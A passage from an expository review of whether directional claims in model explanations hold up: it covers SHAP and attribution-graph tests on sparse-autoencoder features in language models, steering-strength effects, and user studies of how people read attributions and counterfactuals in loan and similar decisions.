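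Michiels and colleagues' method follows the causal links between inputs and divides each attribution into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. For example, A's attribution would be entirely indirect. They compared several methods with the effects of interventions in a simulated system whose equations they knew, and theirs matched those effects best. But the model was linear, their method had access to the true equations, and the comparison concerned the ranking of the features, so it doesn't show how often each method would get a direction wrong.

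Such errors can occur even with a very simple model, as in the earlier example of an applicant whose spending rises faster than income. In Bilodeau and colleagues' test, the direction of income would still be "up", because the test keeps spending fixed.

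## Interventions inside language models: whether internal features push outputs the way explanations say

In the loan model, affordability is an intermediate variable because the lender wrote an equation for it, but nobody writes such equations for a language model. Between the prompt and the next word, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a single activation usually has no clear meaning. Researchers therefore have to find the intermediate variables before they can test whether one of them raises or lowers the output. When the output doesn't move in the predicted direction, the explanation may be wrong about the variable's effect, or the variable may poorly describe what the model computes.

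### Features, ablation and steering

The usual tool for finding the variables is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few learned directions. If x is the list at one layer and one position in the text, then

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant. Each direction dⱼ is a feature, in a different sense from the input features of earlier sections, and aⱼ is its activation, which is never negative. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, but nearly all of them are zero for any given text. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. A name found this way describes when the feature is active, which leaves open what it does to the output.

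Researchers intervene on a feature to find out what it does. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, and steering adds a chosen amount to it. The researchers then run the rest of the model as usual and compare its output with and without the change. The output is often a logit, the score the model gives a possible next token (a word or part of a word) before converting scores into probabilities.

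Each intervention needs its own run, so researchers often use a gradient to estimate many effects at once. For each feature, they multiply the slope of the output with respect to that feature by the planned change in the feature. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and ablating a strongly active feature is a large change. The slope can change as the feature changes because later layers contain thresholds, rescale their inputs, and use attention, which determines how much information the model takes from each earlier position.

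### SHAP scores and measured effects in GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed compare attribution scores for such features with the effects of intervening on them. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at its seventh layer. The texts were single positive or negative sentences from film reviews.

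Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained two classifiers, or probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from its feature activations. The linear probe was right about 76 per cent of the time, and the other, a small neural network, about 74 per cent. They then used SHAP and two related methods to assign each feature a share in the probe's output, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Finally, they steered the 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences. They steered these one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", calculated as the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

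The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects. A value of 1 means the features rank in the same order by score and by effect, and 0 means no relation. The "size" column uses absolute values, and the "direction" column keeps the signs.

| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
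| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Slope times distance from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP scores were weakly related to the size of the effects and had no detectable relation to their direction. Of the scores, only the linear probe's weights tracked direction.

For the linear probe, the formula for the averaged score explains much of this. The score is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences used as the baseline. Both sets are drawn at random from the same reviews, so the difference is mostly chance. For example, a feature with a weight of +2, a mean of 0.48 in the sentences and a mean of 0.50 in the background scores −0.04, but if the background mean were 0.46, it would score +0.04. The sign is therefore nearly random, while the size still reflects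 the weight and how much the feature's activation varies. The result is strong evidence against reading a direction from averaged scores, but much weaker evidence about scores for a single sentence.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested single sentences too. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest scores in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores, and ablated each one. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, which would favour the sentence's own scores, so the fairer comparison includes only active features:

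| Probe | Correlation with | Sentence's own scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Linear | size | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Neural network | direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |
| Neural network | size | 0.077 | 0.371 |

A sentence's own scores predicted direction better than the averaged scores in about nine out of ten sentences, though the correlations are still low. All 100 comparisons use the same averaged scores, so if many of those scores had the wrong sign by chance, every correlation could drop together. The negative correlations for averaged scores therefore may not mean that their signs are systematically reversed.

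Natural sentences don't show which features ought to matter, so the researchers also edited sentences in ways whose effect they knew. They deleted the only emotional word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral ones. Then they checked whether the features whose activation had changed received higher scores than randomly chosen others. On this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP got 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The test doesn't show whether the signs were right.

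### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Agreement among the three attribution methods is weak evidence that they found the features that matter, because they share a target, a baseline and much of their arithmetic, and so also share their errors. For the neural-network probe, the methods ranked features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. For the linear probe, they agreed perfectly because all three reduce to the same formula, but their attributions had about zero correlation with the direction of the measured effects. Agreement would be stronger evidence between methods that could fail independently, such as an attribution and an intervention.

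The study has another mismatch, because its scores explain a probe but the effects occur in GPT-2. A probe can use anything that goes along with praise. If reviewers mention film festivals mostly in positive reviews, a "festival" feature may get a positive weight even though steering it doesn't change GPT-2's preference for "wonderful". That preference is also an imperfect measure of sentiment, since it moved in the expected direction for only 70 per cent of the insertions and 77 per cent of the deletions. In ten further tests on random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests, although samples that small could easily miss a moderate effect. The study also covers only one small, old model, one layer and one task.

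*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern in a study that includes the larger Llama-3.1-8B. One score, a coefficient, had the opposite sign to the effect of steering in 50, 43, 21 and 40 per cent of cases in four sets of tests. The attribution had the wrong sign in 3 of 756 cases when the researchers steered by two standard deviations, in 17 at five, and in 44 at ten. So the success of probe weights in GPT-2 may not carry over to other models, and an attribution can be a good guide to the direction of an effect, though it was less reliable under stronger steering.

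### Graphs whose links have signs

Attributions can also describe how features affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the best-known version at Anthropic, for a small research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Instead of an ordinary autoencoder, they trained a related network whose features reproduce the output of some of the model's layers. For one prompt, they then drew an attribution graph in which the nodes are active features and possible next tokens, and the weight of the link from s to t is

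A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the slope of t's input with respect to it. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features about basketball have positive links to the token "basketball" and negative links to "football". Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, describes an open library that draws such graphs for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-1B and Qwen3-4B.

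These signs avoid one problem with SHAP. The weight of a link is a slope times a distance from a baseline of zero. An active feature is always above zero, so the link has the same sign as the slope. If the baseline were a mean, a below-average value could reverse the sign.

The links are exact for a simplified copy of the model in which attention and rescaling stay fixed at their values for the prompt. Interventions can test whether the links also describe the real model, but not every intervention does. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed in their interventions too, and they point out that direct links are then "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative test is of indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which changes a third or the output.

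The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with an influence score that adds up all the paths between two features. The rank correlation was 0.72. But the score uses the absolute value of each link, so the test shows that the graphs identify strong effects, not that they get the direction right. Even if the score had kept the signs, the theory of monotone models shows that signs along different paths can't simply be added. In the case studies, the directions were usually as expected, but the researchers mostly changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which makes a confirmation more likely.

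Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured how often the sign of a link between two features matches the sign of its effect in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of autoencoder: one learns features of single tokens, one learns features of whole conversation turns, and one learns both. For each of 300 conversations and each kind of autoencoder, they drew a graph of links between features, took the 40 highest-weighted links between layers, pushed the first feature of each link by one unit, and measured the change in the second. The signs matched in almost 100 per cent of these 36,000 interventions, and in at least 95 per cent of those in every graph.

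This is the best result for stated directions in any of these studies, but the conditions were favourable. The pushes were small, and the test left out weak links, whose signs are easiest to get wrong. If "highest-weighted" means the most positive links, rather than the largest in either direction, the test also provides little evidence about negative links. Predicted and measured sizes matched less well in longer conversations, which Der and colleagues attribute to effects that a linear estimate omits. They measured the input to the next feature, so the test doesn't show whether the model's reply would have changed in the direction that a chain of links suggests.

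### How far a sign reaches

Der and colleagues also measured the second feature before its autoencoder had selected the active features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that this selection can completely undo a prediction in a common autoencoder design. In that design, the autoencoder scores every feature, keeps the k largest positive scores as activations, and sets the rest to zero.

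Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so their activations are 5.0, 3.0 and 0. An intervention on an earlier feature raises the third score by 0.2 and leaves the others alone. The third score now exceeds the second, and the activations become 5.0, 0 and 3.1. An attribution graph predicts no change, because the third feature was inactive and the first two scores did not change. The intervention switches off the second feature even though no negative link leads to it.

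Li measured how often this happens in five pairs of autoencoders at neighbouring layers of small models from Pythia, a family of open research models. Reducing one feature's value by 10 per cent changed the set of active features at the next layer in 19 to 25 per cent of cases, and ablating the feature changed it in 74 to 89 per cent. When ablation changed the set, the features that entered or left it accounted for most of the total change in activations.

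Li's remedy is to add the predicted changes to all the scores and then select the top k again. On an error scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change, this reduced the median error for ablations from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair. But the better feature predictions gave worse predictions of the output, the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. When Li converted the predicted features back into activations, the features that entered or left the top k produced a larger change than occurred in the model itself. Some of the jumps therefore come from how the autoencoder describes the model, so one feature can switch another off in that description while the model itself changes only slightly.

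When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in their simplified copy and in the real model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

A gradient-based link thus supports the statement "this feature raises that output" only near the present activation, and supports it best when few layers separate the feature from the output. To find out what would happen without the feature, one has to ablate it and run the model.

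### When other components compensate

Even an accurate ablation may not show what a feature was doing, because other components can respond to its absence. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive components might correct for a change and weaken its effect. A small example shows that they could also reverse it. Let A be a feature and B a backup that becomes active only when A falls below 1:

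B = max(0, 1 − A), output = A + 3B.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 (present value) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |

At A's present value of 2, the slope is +1. An attribution graph would show a positive link from A to the output and would omit B, which is inactive. Consistent with that link, steering A upwards raises the output and reducing A to 1 lowers it. But ablating A raises the output to 3. If the last line of the model were A + 2B instead, ablation would leave the output at 2, and a researcher might conclude that A had no effect. A does not have a local monotone influence in either version, though in both it would be correct to say that A raises the output for changes of up to one unit from its present value.

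Holding B at zero during the ablation would recover the direct effect, because the output would then fall to 0. This is a different counterfactual, and an experiment's design determines which of the two it measures. Ameisen and colleagues hold the outputs of a chosen range of layers fixed, so nothing within that range can compensate, and they hold attention fixed throughout. They therefore measure which way a feature pushes under those restrictions. A user who steers the deployed model imposes no such restrictions, so the model's attention can shift in response.

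Inactive features matter in real models too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the prompt names a well-known person. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include these inactive features, but a standard graph leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation, which would find B in the example.

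Several features often have similar effects, so removing one changes little. To get a noticeable effect, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so an effect in the expected direction at −1 or −5 times the original value supports the sign of the link but doesn't establish what would have happened without the feature.

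### Turning up the steering strength

Compensation concerns reductions in a feature. For increases, a similar question is whether an output that rises with a little steering keeps rising with more. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) answer this for a simplified language model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They steer along the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without a concept, such as joy, rather than along an autoencoder feature.

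In their model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each next token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) measures how strongly the token is associated with the concept, as its average log probability after texts with the concept minus its average after other texts. As α increases, a token gains probability while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. Once the average passes a token's own M, that token starts to lose probability.

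For example, suppose "happy" has M = 1 and a starting probability of 0.10, "ecstatic" has M = 2 and a starting probability of 0.01, and all other tokens have M = 0.

| Strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a steering strength of about 2.2 and then falls below its starting value, while the total probability of joyful words rises throughout. The claim "steering towards joy raises the output" therefore holds at every strength only if "the output" means the whole group of words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, only those of tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and the total for the target concept always rises.

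They found the same rise and fall of single tokens in eleven real language models. They also had another language model judge whether the concept as a whole was present in the steered replies. Its presence mostly rose along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased, with exceptions, such as when punctuation became the most likely next token and the replies degenerated. They also proved that, as steering strength grows without limit, the output of a real transformer (the usual design of a language model) stops depending on the prompt.

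Studies of other steering methods have also found steady responses, with a similar limit. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a score for how well the output matched the intended type of question rose with steering strength for all seven types tested, but fluency fell at high strengths. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a steady response, along with the strength at which behaviour changes, a range that works well, and the point at which the text collapses.

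A response can also reverse direction while the text still makes sense. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) varies the strength of single features and counts how often the model adds a disclaimer when asked about its identity. For one feature of a Qwen model, the disclaimer rate rises and then falls as strength increases. It was 87.5 per cent without steering and zero at a strength of +1,000. At +500, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. A feature of Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer example at a strength of −200, where the model dropped the disclaimer and spoke coherently as a collective "we".

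In the same experiments, one feature has a steady response. Another has a curve that also rises and falls, but only because the text breaks down. The count of disclaimers drops in both rise-and-fall curves, so we can't tell from the count whether the model has changed its answer or stopped producing sensible text.

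## Studies of people: what readers conclude from statements of direction

A correct statement of direction is useful only if readers draw the right counterfactuals from it. Rago and colleagues call a form of monotonicity a "cardinal principle" in their work on influence-driven explanations, but they evaluated those explanations with proofs and computer experiments, not with people. The later paper on reinforcement explanations left user studies to future work. Other researchers have tested how people read attributions and counterfactuals, but very few asked participants whether raising an input would raise the output.

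### Reading a direction into a score

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in Britain explanations of a model that predicts whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI). The model was a logistic regression for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of each feature's importance, a counterfactual, a map of the prediction as two features vary, and the model itself. For each kind, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was true, but not the other.

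One statement that the bar chart left open was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars had no signs, so the right answer was "cannot infer". Participants understood the bar chart and the map better than the counterfactual or the model, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from those two. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who noticed that the explanation left the question open.

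Some participants may have answered from general knowledge, since many people associate a high BMI with diabetes. Their answer could be true of the model, although the chart gave no evidence for it. The ranking of the four explanations is also uncertain because each had different open statements, and some may have been more tempting than others. The study suggests that people supply a direction when a chart has none, which is a different mistake from reading a positive score as "more is better".

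In an older experiment with signed explanations, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group of 100 received no explanation. The others received a points system that showed how the model worked, Shapley scores, or two counterfactuals with the loan amount and duration at which the decision would change. The first three rows of the table give the average number of correct answers out of two, and the last gives agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

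| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley scores | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this feature count for or against you? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How should you change the amount and duration? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen if other features changed? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| "I have the means to modify my application" (paraphrased) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |

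People shown Shapley scores were the best at telling whether a feature had counted for or against them. They were hardly better than people given no explanation at choosing how to change their application, but they felt significantly more able to do so.

This comes close to showing that people can read a sign correctly and still not know which change would help. However, the two tests used different features, so no participant had to read a feature's score and then decide how to change that same feature. The model was also odd, because the right choice was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,000. Many participants may have followed common sense and asked for less, or answered "I don't know", and the averages don't separate these answers.

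Counterfactuals helped with the two features they mentioned but lowered scores on the others. John-Mathews suggests that they draw attention away from the other features. Or some readers may have realised that the counterfactuals gave no information about those features and chosen "I don't know", which counted as a failure.

People use scores to decide what to change. Participants in *EUCA* (2021) tended to act first on the features with the highest importance. But *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) found that attributions helped people's decisions only marginally and sometimes made them worse. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations less well for cases close to the decision boundary. Applicants who narrowly missed getting a loan are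 close to that boundary, and a small change could matter most to them.

None of these studies reports a direct test of whether people take a positive score to mean "more is better." Such a test would need a model in which an input has a positive score but increasing it lowers the output. In the loan model from the first section, an income of 2 contributes +1 for an applicant without debt, but an income of 3 would lower the model's output. An experimenter could show people the +1 and ask what a higher income would do.

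### Single counterfactuals and regions

Researchers have better evidence about how people use counterfactual explanations. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked 252 adults in the United States to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. The algorithm was a random forest that used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. For each refusal, 125 participants saw a single counterfactual, such as an income of $854. The other 127 saw a region, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. The region guaranteed approval as long as every feature stayed within its range.

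Participants answered four questions of each of these types:

- Which change is most likely to get this application approved?
- How would the algorithm decide this new application?
- Which feature of this approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to lead to a refusal?

People shown regions answered an average of 9.24 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for people shown single counterfactuals. Presenting the explanation as a table, as text or on number lines made no significant difference to these scores.

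Random guessing would give about 4.3 correct answers if a prediction counts as right whenever it is on the correct side of the decision, so people with single counterfactuals did only slightly better than chance. A single counterfactual doesn't contain the answers to many of these questions, so the low score doesn't mean that they misread the explanation. For the last type of question, for instance, the researchers moved one feature close to the edge of the approved range, and only people with regions could see that range. The result shows that people can use the limits of a region when they have them.

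Readers can also infer too much from a region, which guarantees approval inside its limits but doesn't determine what happens outside them. One participant wrote that an application with any value outside the ranges would be rejected, which doesn't follow. The scores don't show how common this mistake was.

Regions have not been shown to help people predict the model's output for other cases. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. They randomly gave each person no explanation, SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or intervals. The counterfactuals and intervals showed how a house would have to differ for the predicted price to be €50,000 lower.

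In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation before estimating the true price. Of the three groups given explanations, only the one shown intervals made significantly smaller errors than the group given none. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior.

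The next 20 trials were a better test of whether people understood the model. Participants saw only the features of a new house and had to predict the model's output, with feedback and an explanation after each attempt. No group did significantly better than another. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, people could consult a region while answering questions about it, but here they had to apply what they had learned to different houses. A region for one house need not apply to another, so even careful readers might have learned little that helped them. This task was also harder because it involved ten features and required participants to predict a price instead of a yes-or-no decision.

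### Whether people expect monotonicity

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* argues that a loan applicant would assume monotonicity, but does not test this. The closest evidence comes from the written answers in VanNostrand and colleagues' study, and some of it contradicts the claim. Of the 125 people given single counterfactuals, 45 judged an application by how close its values were to the recommended ones.

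Closeness and monotonicity can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the recommended bank balance is $14,000. Someone who expects monotonicity would think $20,000 is safer than $13,500. Someone who judges by closeness to the recommendation would prefer $13,500, which may not be enough.

The experiment may have discouraged people from expecting monotonicity. The researchers deliberately included surprising recommendations, such as earning a lower income, and told participants to ignore their prior expectations. Participants might rely on closeness less often if a bank recommended saving more.

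Even with these instructions, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the algorithm required particular values. Some objected that a lower income and a larger loan should not help an application, and a few suspected that the lender was predatory. These reactions show that people expect familiar features to work in a particular direction. This differs from expecting monotonicity, because a person can believe that a higher income generally helps without believing that it helps at every level, and a model can be monotone in the direction that people find absurd.

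*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studied surprising directions in a sentiment classifier. Without help, participants correctly judged whether a word was evidence of positive or negative sentiment only 50 per cent of the time. They did significantly better when they could see how the positive and negative labels were distributed. The researchers had chosen words with counterintuitive directions, so the 50 per cent doesn't apply to ordinary words. But the result suggests that people may need evidence before they accept a surprising direction.

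### Counterfactuals, causes and kinds of feature

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual with causal explanations. Their 127 participants used an imaginary app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app bases its prediction on the amount drunk, the duration of drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group read only that he was over the limit.

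Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, with feedback and an explanation after each, and then in 40 new cases without either. Across both phases, accuracy was 63.6 per cent with counterfactuals, 61.4 per cent with causal explanations and 59.0 per cent in the control group. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40.

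Warren and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help because they make people consider more than one possibility. They cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual but only one when they heard a causal claim. But in their own experiment, the advantage of counterfactuals over causal explanations was too small to distinguish from chance.

The kind of feature mattered more. Accuracy improved between the two phases for gender and stomach fullness, but not for the three numerical features. This happened whichever explanation people received, so the improvement may have come from practice and feedback. The difference between features may be because a feature with two values has only one alternative, so a single counterfactual shows the full effect of changing it in that case. A counterfactual about weight shows the result for only one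 of many possible weights. Warren and colleagues also found some evidence that accuracy was lower for features with more distinct values, which ranged from two for gender to 60 for the duration of drinking.

This experiment could not detect people who wrongly expect monotonicity. The app's formula is monotone in all three numerical features, so a participant who assumed a fixed direction would always have been right. For example, drinking more always raises the estimated alcohol level, and weighing more always lowers it.

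### Choosing what to change

People also have to decide which of several possible changes to make. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, studied this with participants who played career counsellors for fictional students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. The participants chose up to four courses, each adding one star to one of the student's four skills. They had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

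In the first experiment, 100 participants each used counterfactuals in some tasks and lists in others. A counterfactual gave one set of skill levels that would be enough, and a list gave the three most important skills in order. The success rates were almost the same, at 78.5 per cent with counterfactuals and 77.2 per cent with lists.

The explanations did not reflect when the courses were available. In some tasks, the courses implied by the counterfactual took three semesters, although another combination took only two. In those tasks, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with lists. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, the averages were 2.00 with counterfactuals and 2.08 with lists.

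Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when another route was faster. They may have mistaken one sufficient set of changes for the only one, or preferred guaranteed success to a faster plan that might fail. In another experiment, people given two counterfactuals succeeded more often than people given lists, but their plans were still slower when the timetable didn't suit the recommendations.

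The lists worked well partly because the direction was obvious. A course could only add stars, and the model gave every skill a positive weight, so improving a skill never hurt. A refused borrower who reads only "length of residence" or "loan amount" would also have to work out whether to raise or lower it.

### Preference, trust and real stakes

People do not always prefer the explanations that help them most. In Upadhyay and colleagues' first experiment, 74 per cent of participants preferred counterfactuals to lists, although success rates were similar and plans were slower with counterfactuals when the timetable was awkward. In another experiment, 76 per cent preferred a bar chart of feature importance to the list, though it did not significantly improve success either. Warren and colleagues found that people trusted counterfactuals more than causal explanations and were more satisfied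 with them, but were not significantly more accurate when using them.

Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people understand, but many studies rely on them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated counterfactuals on qualities such as satisfaction and perceived accuracy. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings from 206 people to predict how satisfying an explanation will be. These studies can help designers make explanations that people like, but a satisfied reader may still wrongly predict how a higher income would change the model's output.

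VanNostrand and colleagues found a closer match between confidence and performance: people who thought they understood the algorithm tended to score higher. But regions raised both confidence and scores, so the match may partly reflect the difference between the two groups rather than people's ability to judge their own understanding.

Röber and colleagues measured trust by having participants choose, in 30 further trials, whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. Participants given intervals chose the model more often than those given no explanation, but only when they could see all the features of the house. The model's accuracy was the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would also make people rely too much on a bad model.

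In all these experiments, the decisions did not affect the participants' own loans, jobs or health. The rewards were also small. For example, VanNostrand and colleagues paid up to $2 for correct answers, and Upadhyay and colleagues paid five cents per task for finding the fastest possible successful plan. Someone whose own loan is at stake might read an explanation more carefully, or might be too distressed to do so. They would also know which changes they could make, and might have to keep to a plan for years. None of these studies followed people until they reapplied.

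Ethical concerns make realistic experiments difficult. VanNostrand and colleagues decided against using data on criminal reoffending or university admissions because even a simulated decision of that kind might distress some participants.
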